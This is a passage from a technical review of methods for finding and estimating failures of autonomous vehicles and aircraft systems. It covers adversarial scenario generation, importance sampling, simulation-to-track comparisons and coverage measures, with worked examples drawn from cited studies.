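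Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the road type, movements and roadworks of their cluster. The car collided in four of the 20 before any adjustment. All four contained roadworks, one of them by mistake. The car often hit the cones, and it reacted less to cones than to larger obstacles. After one round of adjustment, the vehicles came closer together in 14 of the other 16 scenarios, in one case to within 12 centimetres.

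The simulated crashes are only partly based on real ones. The reports supplied the road type and the movements, but the language model set the exact speeds and distances. For one cluster, the reports contained no useful information, so the model invented a plausible crash. It was also instructed to replace crashes that the simulator could not reproduce, or that did not test the driving software because the other driver had been careless.

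Clustering also gives rare crashes more weight. Roadworks appeared in 9 of the 235 reports, or about 4%, but in three of the 20 clusters. This is sensible for a small set of tests, because otherwise nearly half the tests would cover the most common type of crash, which accounts for 104 of the reports.

### Why the failure rates cannot be ranked

| Generator | Software it tested | Measure of realism | Measure of difficulty | Main failure figure |
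|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | a research planner | likeness to recorded speeds and accelerations | collisions with a car that does not react, and how often the planner finds a way through | 76.1% of scenes |
| ScenePilot | research controllers and planners, and the simulator's own drivers | whether braking and steering could prevent the crash | collisions and an overall driving score | 89.3% of replays |
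| SafePlanner | Baidu Apollo 7.0 | standard categories of manoeuvre and a safe starting distance | collisions, long stops and unfinished missions | 2.5% of tests |
| Crash-report method | a simple driving formula | match with the crash reports | smallest gap between the vehicles | 4 of 20 scenarios |

ScenePilot's figure is about 36 times SafePlanner's, but that doesn't show which test is better. Ruan and colleagues kept the ten worst of 3,000 runs on each route and replayed only those, while Kim and colleagues counted every test, including early ones that the search had not yet improved. In the runs behind SaFeR's 76.1%, the car was replaying a recording, so the figure is not a failure rate for any driving software.

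The same label can also cover different measurements. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) reports both a collision rate and the share of recorded scenes from which its method can produce any collision. A generator that skipped difficult scenes could have a high collision rate but a low share. The paper also reports how often the adversary's vehicle leaves the road, which none of the four studies in the table uses as its main test of realism.

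The studies also define realism differently. ScenePilot's test could accept a head-on swerve at the limit of a car's grip because the laws of physics allow it, while SaFeR's traffic model could rate the same swerve as highly unrealistic. If the check on avoidability were switched off, SaFeR could accept an ordinary lane change that leaves the tested car no room to escape.

Only Kim and colleagues tested production-grade software. They used the open-source release in a simulator, so their results do not show whether any vehicle in service has the same faults. The high collision rates in the other studies come from research software and simple controllers, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a commercial driverless car would fail in the same scenes.

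A fair ranking of the generators would need each one to attack the same driving software, from the same starting scenes, with the same number of simulator runs. Someone independent would have to judge which collisions were avoidable. Counting causes would also be better than counting collisions, since the 520 failures Kim and colleagues reported gave an engineer 15 problems to fix.

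## Estimating how often a system fails

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports three ways of testing the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In each simulated run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and sensor errors made that vehicle appear to be in the wrong place. When the researchers drew the errors at random, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. When a diffusion model generated the errors, it collided in 3.1% of 300 runs. With adaptive stress testing, it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs.

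All the runs tested the same planner, so the two adversarial percentages mostly measure how hard each search pushed it. Only the random runs put a limit on the failure rate. By the 3/*p* rule, 2,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the truck would collide in fewer than about one in 670 such encounters, given this model of sensor errors. Hand-written scenarios have the same problem as adversarial ones. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator, notes that crash rates from predefined scenarios are unreliable because the mix of scenarios does not match that on real roads.

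A developer still needs a failure rate to compare with a limit, such as the break-even point of one at-fault accident in 100 million miles. A tester can calculate this rate from adversarial tests if they keep track of how much more likely the tests made each scenario.

### Weighting each result

In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a test distribution *q*, in which dangerous events are more common than in real use. Each run gets a weight, which is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test:

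*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs:

*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) · 1{*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∉ ψ}.

Suppose a pedestrian turns back halfway across in one real crossing in 1,000, and the car hits her in half of those cases. The real failure probability is then 0.0005. If the tester makes her turn back in half of the test runs, a quarter of the runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 0.25 × 0.002 gives 0.0005 again. The method works because a scenario that makes up a fraction *q*(*x*) of the test runs and has a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) contributes *p*(*x*) on average. The tester chooses *q*, but *p* comes from a model of the environment, and any error in that model carries over into the estimate.

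For a failure with a real probability of 1 in 100,000, random testing needs about 10 million runs to estimate the probability with a 10% error. Now suppose the test makes the failure happen once in ten runs and every failed run has the same weight, 0.00001/0.1 = 1/10,000. The relative error is then

√((1 − 0.1)/(0.1*n*)) = √(9/*n*),

which is 10% when *n* is 900. Those 900 runs would contain about 90 failures, and 90 × (1/10,000)/900 is 1 in 100,000. If each run simulates a minute of driving in real time, one processor could finish them in 15 hours instead of 19 years.

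In the ideal test, every run would fail, and the failures would appear in the same proportions as in real use. Each run's weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to find it exactly. Building this test requires already knowing that probability, so practical methods try to approximate the test instead.

### When the test overlooks a kind of failure

The figure of 900 runs depends on every failure having the same weight. Suppose the 1 in 100,000 combines two kinds of failure, each with a real probability of 1 in 200,000. The test produces the first kind in 9.9% of runs and the second, which the tester did not anticipate, in only 0.1%. One run in ten still fails, but a failure of the second kind now has a weight of 1/200, about 100 times the weight of the first.

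In 900 runs, there is a 41% chance that the neglected kind never appears. The estimate will then be about 1 in 200,000, half the true value. Because the failures that did appear all have the same weight, the tester would calculate a relative error of about 10% and see no sign of the mistake in the results. If the neglected kind appears once, the estimate is nearly right, and if it appears twice, the estimate is about 60% too high. The average over many such tests would be correct, but a developer usually runs only one. Reducing the true relative error to 10% would take about 25,000 runs.

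If the test can never produce the second kind, the estimate stays at half the true value however many runs the tester adds. To rule this out, Uesato and colleagues require that every scenario that can both occur in use and end in failure have some chance of appearing in the test. A tester can meet this condition by drawing some of the runs from the ordinary distribution *p*. If a tenth of the runs come from *p*, no weight can exceed 10. But a short test will usually still miss a very rare failure that appears only in those ordinary runs.

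Systems often have several separate kinds of failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes this as common in applications from building structures to aerospace, and *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates are less stable in such cases. A search can therefore succeed in finding failures and still be a poor basis for an estimate. In the truck tests, adaptive stress testing was the cheapest way to find collisions, at about two cents of computing each, but Warner and colleagues warn that it tends to find the same pattern repeatedly. The diffusion model cost about 50 cents per collision and found more varied and more probable ones, but four of its nine collisions required harder braking than the truck was capable of.

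### Learning from weaker versions of the same program

To choose *q*, a tester has to know roughly where the failures are, but a good program may fail too rarely for the tester to learn this from its own runs. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, solved this problem by training their failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the program.

The researchers tested two kinds of program. One drove a car alone around a simulated race track, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The other controlled the standing humanoid, and the starting condition was its pose. The predictor estimated the probability of failure, *f*, from a given start. It needed no extra runs, because the researchers had already recorded each run's starting condition during training, how far the training had progressed, and whether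 the run failed.

To find a failure, the search drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the program only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the program failed. Drawing and scoring the candidates took little computation compared with running the simulator.

To estimate the failure probability, Uesato and colleagues had to sample less aggressively. They drew a random start and accepted it with probability √*f*, where *f* is the predicted risk of failure. They accepted a pose with a predicted risk of 1 in 100 one time in 10, and a pose with a risk of 1 in 10,000 one time in 100. A failure from the second pose then had ten times the weight of a failure from the first. Accepting starts in proportion to *f* would find more failures, but low-risk poses would appear so rarely that a single failure among them could dominate the estimate. Uesato and colleagues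 proved that the square root gives the most precise estimate when *f* is accurate and the same start can end in success or failure.

The table gives the median number of runs to a first failure and the number needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| | With the predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, driving | 5 | 1,000 |
| First failure, humanoid | 33 | 110,000 |
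| Estimate, driving | 750 | 11,000 |
| Estimate, humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 |

The predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a first failure by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but reduced the number needed for an estimate by factors of only about 14 and 34. The gain was smaller because an estimate has to include every important kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at any failure. If an estimate may be off by a factor of three, a result of one accident in 200 million miles would not show whether a car meets a limit of one in 100 million.

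The savings in time were smaller than the savings in runs because the predictor took time to train. For the humanoid, finding a failure took 77 hours on average with random testing and 76 minutes with the predictor, including 70 minutes to train it. A simpler method, rerunning the starting poses that had caused failures during training, needed about 10,000 runs for the humanoid. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid programs, because that program had learned to handle those poses but still failed from others.

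Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid program. With random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so there was no way to rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked with random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so choosing the latest version would have been a mistake.

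The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the version. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the network can learn which starts are difficult from about a thousandth as many runs as it would need with the final version. The method does not require the exact weakness of the final version, because multiplying every predicted risk by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged.

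The assumption is wrong when a new version fails in a way that earlier versions did not, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. A predictor trained on earlier releases would have had no examples of that failure and might have rated encounters with school buses as safe. The test would then have included few of them, and the estimated failure rate would probably have been too low.

Uesato and colleagues suggest some protection against this. A predictor trained on weak versions usually overestimates risk, which wastes runs but doesn't hide failures. Their humanoid predictor also gave higher risks to poses unlike any it had seen. A tester can also run random testing alongside the predictor and use the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help if the new failure is too rare for random testing to find.

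### Dangerous traffic on a simulated Californian highway

The race track had no other vehicles. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated the risk to a car in traffic. They simulated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with five other vehicles driven by neural networks trained on recordings of traffic on that road.

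A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, meaning how soon two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they were, fell below a set threshold. Because time to collision is a continuous score, the researchers could use the cross-entropy method to find a test distribution without data from weaker versions. In each round they ran 5,000 simulations, took the most dangerous 1%, and shifted the distribution of starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those runs. They limited the shift in driving styles so that the other drivers still behaved reasonably like humans.

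After 100 rounds, they drew 100,000 runs from the learned distribution and weighted the results. For comparison, they drew two samples from ordinary traffic, one of 100,000 runs and one of 1.3 million. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that steered by lidar.

| Threshold | Ordinary traffic, 1.3 million runs | Ordinary traffic, 100,000 runs | Learned distribution, 100,000 runs |
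|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing. The table shows a smaller gain in precision. At 0.15 seconds, the learned distribution halved the standard error, a reduction that would otherwise require about four times as many runs, but at 0.20 seconds it gave no gain. The estimate at 0.19 seconds is also about 2.5 standard errors below the one from 1.3 million ordinary runs, which may mean that the learned distribution undersampled some dangerous situations.

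These figures also leave out the 500,000 runs used to learn the distribution. If the researchers had spent all 600,000 runs on ordinary traffic, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.6 per million, roughly half the error they got. For this car, the method therefore used more runs than it saved. It becomes worthwhile when the event is rarer or learning the distribution takes fewer runs. For a second car, which steered by camera and took about 15 times as long to simulate, they used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs and still produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events.

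The learned distribution also showed engineers what kind of traffic was dangerous. The other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The distribution favoured sideswipes, partly because the researchers' scoring measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, which is closer to its sides than to its front or back.

### Changing the traffic only at critical moments

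The weights become a problem in longer drives with more vehicles, because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for every manoeuvre in it. If a test made the chosen manoeuvre 10% more likely at each of 130 time steps, the run's weight would be about 1/240,000. Small differences between runs would then produce very large differences in weight, and a few runs could determine the whole estimate.

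*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by rarely altering the traffic's behaviour. The surrounding vehicles normally follow a model of human driving based on large collections of recorded trips. Every tenth of a second, the program checks whether any nearby vehicle could cause a crash in the next second or so. If one could, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes its most dangerous manoeuvre. For example, if a driver would normally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10, a run with the cut-in gets a weight of 1/1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities. At all other moments the ratio is 1.

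The researchers deleted all but the critical moments from the record, joined up what remained, and trained the network on that. This removes much of the training noise that Liu and Feng describe. In a simpler exercise, where the network only had to make the car crash as often as possible, they deleted 99.3% of the time steps. The network still learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

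For the main task, a run without a crash scored zero, and a crash lost points in proportion to its weight. Crashes with large weights make an estimate unstable, and the network learned to make those crashes more frequent in the test, which lowers their weights.

If the network generates its own training data, it can also avoid this reward's penalty by never producing the crashes that incur it. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the network caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed rule instead of the network. The rule always gave the most dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance at critical moments, so the network could no longer keep crashes out of the data.

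The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
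| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one run in 310 with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. Taking the first figure as the failure rate in ordinary traffic would overstate it by a factor of about 20,000. The trained traffic sped up the test by a factor of only 2,100 because the weights still varied. With equal weights, about 9,300 runs would have been enough, so the variation made the test roughly ten times longer.

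Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million runs in ordinary traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with those from the ordinary runs. They also compared crash types and impact speeds. But at the crash rate they report, the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison of individual crash types is based on very few examples.

In the track tests, a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program, drove on an otherwise empty track while a computer sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. Because the software received these positions directly, the tests did not cover errors by its cameras or lidar. The much larger speed-ups were measured with a simplified traffic model, because the full model would have required about 10,000 laps even with the trained traffic, too many for a university team. The results show that the method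 can work with a real car, but the crash rates apply to the simplified traffic.

### A crash rate for Autoware

Some of the same researchers have since built the method into a proposed independent safety test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test's simulated drivers can make the kinds of mistakes that ordinarily cause human crashes. At each time step, a driver has a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes matched real crash records.

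In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of the urban track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, or about a thousand times less often. The test also showed that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed.

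The same study shows how misleading an unweighted percentage would be. In a separate set of scripted tests, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues had chosen more cases from the high-risk range to see whether the software had the skill at all. Autoware passed the tests for six of the 14 skills.

With a failure rate this high, random testing would also have worked. About 33,000 simulated miles would contain 100 crashes, enough to estimate the failure rate with a 10% error. Reaching the same error for a car as safe as a human driver would take 33 million simulated miles, so the weighting would save far more simulation.

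For such a car, though, the program could become less reliable at choosing critical moments. It decides which manoeuvres are dangerous by predicting how a human driver would respond in place of the car under test. If the car would crash in a situation that any human could handle easily, the program may rate the situation as safe and leave the traffic unchanged. The crash could still occur at its natural frequency, but the test would not find it any sooner.

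### Mapping where a runway detector fails

Some systems depend on only a few conditions but are slow to run. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, present a method that uses a small number of runs to build a map of where a system fails. The map is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure under untested conditions and also gives its own uncertainty. In each round, the method picks three new conditions to test:

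- one where the map is most uncertain,
- one on the predicted boundary between failure and success,
- one inside a predicted failure region, chosen according to how likely it is in real use.

Moss and colleagues compared these choices on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known failure probability. They gave each version 90 runs and repeated the experiment five times.

| How the method chose its runs | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
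|---|---|---|
| Uncertain conditions only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Predicted boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The version that found the most failures gave an estimate five times less accurate than the version that found the fewest. It concentrated its runs where failures were already predicted, so they gave little information about the rest. Testing only the boundary was even worse, because the method could concentrate on one region and miss the other. With all three choices, the method also found a more probable failure than any other version.

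The real test used a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automated landing. A flight simulator produced the images for different approach angles and distances to the runway. In 999 runs, the network missed the runway 571 times, or 57%. Weighting each run by how likely its conditions are on a normal approach gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%, about a hundred times lower. Random testing would have found about six failures in the same number of runs and needed about 17,000 runs to estimate the probability with a 10% relative error.

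This figure is the chance of missing the runway in one image, not the chance of a failed landing, which depends on how the rest of the aircraft's software handles a missed detection. Xwing, the company developing the system, was using the method to supplement the usual procedures for aircraft software in the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

The final estimate came from the map instead of the 999 runs. Moss and colleagues divided the two conditions into a grid of 500 by 500 points and added up the probabilities of the points where the map predicted failure. Any failure region missing from the map would therefore be missing from the estimate too. The grid also becomes impractical with more conditions. Adding roll angle, time of day and cloud cover would increase the number of points from 250,000 to about 31 trillion. For larger problems, the researchers suggest other ways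 of choosing the sample.

Researchers can instead use a map only to choose the test distribution, and run the real simulator to find out whether each run fails. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) takes this approach. An inaccurate map then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the average result, as long as the test can still produce every kind of failure.

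### Checking an estimate that random testing cannot reach

Researchers could do enough random runs to confirm the early results. Uesato and colleagues used 20 million for the humanoid, and Feng and colleagues used 234 million to check a rate of about one crash in 6 million runs. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the same kind of check would take tens of billions of runs, so importance sampling is most valuable where its estimates can't be checked directly.

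A tester can still check for signs that an estimate is unreliable. If one failed run supplies half of the total weight, the estimate is unstable, and there may be similar failures that the test has not produced. Estimates from two differently designed tests should agree, and a large difference suggests that at least one test is missing some failures. The tester can also try the method on a weaker version of the software, or on near misses, where random testing is practical, and compare the results. Agreement is reassuring only if the rare failures of the final version resemble these more common events.

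The usual standard error can look small even when the test runs have missed an important failure, so recent work also seeks a firmer guarantee. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* proposes an estimator with a margin of error and a stated confidence level after a limited number of runs. A regulator could use such a bound more easily than a single estimate, but no calculation based on the test runs can account for a failure that the test could never produce.

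## What simulated results show about the real system

A search in a simulator finds failures of a simulated car or aircraft, but the developer needs to know how the real one would behave. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false alarms from false confidence. False alarms are failures that the real system would not have, and they waste engineers' time. False confidence, which can put people in danger, arises when a simulator is not demanding enough to expose failures that the real system does have.

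### Replaying simulated cases on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulated results with a real car. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a digital copy of its streets. The same driving software, Baidu Apollo 3.5, controlled both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

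In every test the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed and hesitated partway. Three numbers defined a case: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far she walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long she hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of her. The researchers drew 1,294 cases at random, and about 2% were unsafe in simulation.

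The researchers picked seven cases to run on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. Running all 1,294 cases at 10 to 15 minutes each would have taken around 270 hours.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5, including a collision |
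| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (3 cases) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (2 cases) | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was a useful guide. If its results were unrelated to the track results, a split as uneven as 5 of 8 against 1 of 15 would happen less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is not fully true of repeated runs of one case. Eight runs are also too few to estimate precisely what share of simulated failures are real, and the share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths.

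Even when a scenario is unsafe both in simulation and on the track, the causes may differ. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data from the six unsafe track runs. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner kept switching between yielding to her and going first. One simulated case failed on the track once because of perception and once because of planning. Engineers could identify a dangerous situation in simulation, but they needed the track data to find out why the real car failed in it.

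Individual runs often differed from the simulation. One case that was safe in simulation, with a closest distance of 5.85 metres, came within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five runs. Fremont and colleagues list possible reasons: GPS errors could shift the car's starting position, an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, the simulated lidar returned fewer points, and Apollo ran on different computers, which affected its timing.

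To remove the effect of errors in setting up the tests, the researchers measured what happened in several track runs and simulated each run's conditions five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. The five simulations of the same conditions also differed from one another.

A firm limit on such differences would allow stronger conclusions. For example, if the real distance between car and pedestrian were always within one metre of the simulated distance, a simulated distance above 3.5 metres would guarantee a real one above 2.5 metres. Fremont and colleagues found that the worst deviation between real and simulated paths was between 5 and 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds, which is far too large for such a guarantee.

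The unsafe cases in this study came from random sampling, and failures found by an adversarial search may be less likely to occur in the real system. For example, if the simulated brakes are too weak on slopes, random sampling will produce a few false alarms on slopes, but almost all the failures a search finds may be false alarms of this kind.

### Moving failures from a cheap simulator to a detailed one

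A more detailed simulator should give fewer false alarms, but it may be too slow for the many thousands of steps that a search needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, do most of the searching in a cheap simulator and then adapt the failure to a detailed one:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
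2. Replay those disturbances in the detailed simulator, and start the search ten steps before the end of the replay. Only the last few disturbances then have to be right.
3. When the search finds a failure from that point, move the start four steps earlier and search again. Continue until the search covers the whole run.
4. If the search reaches its limit without finding a failure, move the start earlier anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the original failure as false.

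The search can deviate from the replay, so it can repair a sequence that no longer causes a collision in the detailed simulator but is close to one that does. The method needs a simulator that can start mid-run.

Koren and colleagues tested it on the simple car and crosswalk from their earlier work. The table gives the number of simulator steps needed to find a failure.

| What the detailed simulator added | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, starting from a cheap failure | Detailed steps, also reusing the trained network | Cheap steps |
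|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.1 s instead of 0.5 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Exact values instead of one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Software that smooths noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Simulated lidar and a map built from it | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

Starting from a failure found in a simpler simulation cut the number of detailed simulation steps to between 5% and 44% of those in a direct search. The overall saving depends on how long the simpler steps take. In the third comparison, the method saved 26,200 detailed steps but used 112,000 simpler ones, so without the trained network it saves time only if a simpler step takes less than about 23% of the time of a detailed one. In the fourth, it would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long.

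Reusing the network trained in the low-fidelity simulator saved even more, but in other trials it found no failure where a new network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the trained network no longer produced varied disturbances. They recommend using it first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

In DriveSim, a detailed simulator from NVIDIA, the method also found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 45,000 steps would take more than four days.

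Every reported case study ended with a failure in the detailed simulator, so the results do not show how reliably the method rejects failures that exist only in the simpler simulator. A rejection means only that the search found no similar failure in the detailed simulator within its limits. The method can also miss failures that have no counterpart in the simpler simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this when the aim is to find one instructive failure, but warn that missing such failures could badly distort an estimate of the failure probability.

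### Failures that a simulator hides or invents

Even a detailed simulator can produce results that don't hold on the road. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares results from a small model car on indoor tracks with results from a simulated copy. The study tested a modular driving program, with separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning and control, and an end-to-end program, in which a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands.

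The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car moved around the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual obstacles into the data from the car's real sensors. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

| Software and track | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
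|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced false confidence in the first and third rows and false alarms in the second. The end-to-end network was trained on real camera images, which probably explains why it failed with simulated ones on the difficult track.

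The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, travelling 30% too far for a given throttle setting and turning left much too tightly. But the sensors mattered more. When the researchers gave the modular planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car had no failures in eight runs. Mixed reality reproduced the real failure counts because it kept the real sensor data. Its virtual obstacles also cannot damage the car. There were few runs, though, and driving a model car in a laboratory is very different from driving in traffic.

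Research on simulator realism often doesn't measure test results. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight used pass/fail or disengagement rates. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, but a tiny timing error can turn a safe stop into a collision.

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study covering several companies, reported similar problems. They said shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to simulate. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may therefore be unsuitable for testing perception. Companies also compress neural networks to run on the car's computer, so the software in the car can differ from the version that passed the original tests.

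Some developers now use learned simulators, in which a neural network trained on recorded driving generates what the cameras would show after each action by the car. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving model in such a simulator and on real roads. The versions ranked the same in both for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, the true correlations could be much weaker. A correct ranking would help a developer choose a version but would not show how often that version fails.

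A learned simulator may also be least reliable during the unusual events that an adversarial search creates. It can match its recordings closely and still respond wrongly when the car does something the recorded car did not. Rahmani and colleagues note that earlier surveys of traffic simulation had not dealt with the need for simulators to respond correctly in such cases.

### When the search finds nothing

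When a search finds no failure, it may have missed one, or the simulator may be unable to produce the conditions that cause one. The 3/*p* rule applies only to runs drawn at random from expected use, whereas ten thousand runs chosen by a search could all be slight variations of one near miss.

A developer can measure how well the search finds faults by trying it on software with known faults, such as an older version or a copy in which engineers have planted some. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the real software has a certain kind of fault, and the search finds 90% of planted faults of that kind. If the search then finds no such fault in the real software, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If it finds only 30% of the planted faults, the same result lowers the chance to about 15%. These figures hold only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real one would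 be.

Coverage measures also help engineers interpret tests that find no failures. The simplest measure divides each quantity into ranges and counts how many combinations of ranges contain at least one run. With ten ranges for each of the three quantities in the GoMentum tests, 1,294 random runs would reach about 73% of the 1,000 combinations. With six quantities, the same number of runs would reach about 0.1% of the million combinations. Engineers can reduce the number of runs needed by covering every combination of ranges for each pair of quantities instead. For six quantities, this takes somewhat more than 100 well-chosen runs, but it can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

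A single run without a failure is weak evidence about a combination of values, since runs of one GoMentum case gave distances from 3 to 14 metres. Coverage can also be high even when the tests vary the wrong quantities. For example, they could cover every position and speed of the pedestrian without ever making the car's sensors lose sight of her.

A stopping rule sets in advance when the search may end. It might require reaching a coverage target, completing a fixed number of runs, or going a long period without a failure that has a new cause. For the last of these, engineers can use an estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is roughly the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures. If three of the 15 causes that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo had appeared only once in the 520 failures, the chance would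 be about 0.6%. The estimate applies only to more failures of the same sort from the same search. A different search, or real traffic, could reveal new causes much more often.

If the disturbance model leaves out the cause of a failure, such as the modular model car's perception errors, the search can't find that failure under any stopping rule. A model can also include the right disturbance but make it far too unlikely. If a camera misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about one in 10 trillion, and a search for the most likely failure will give such a run almost no weight. But glare or an odd posture may last for several frames and cause a miss in each. If each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the probability of ten in a row is about 0.7%.

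More runs do not correct a modelling error. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that tests sharing such an error are not independent evidence. If the simulator models heavy rain wrongly, a million runs without a failure show little about how the car drives in real heavy rain.

### What researchers have proved about ACAS X

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes two aircraft with equations of motion. For each type of advisory, it gives, with proof, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near mid-air collision.

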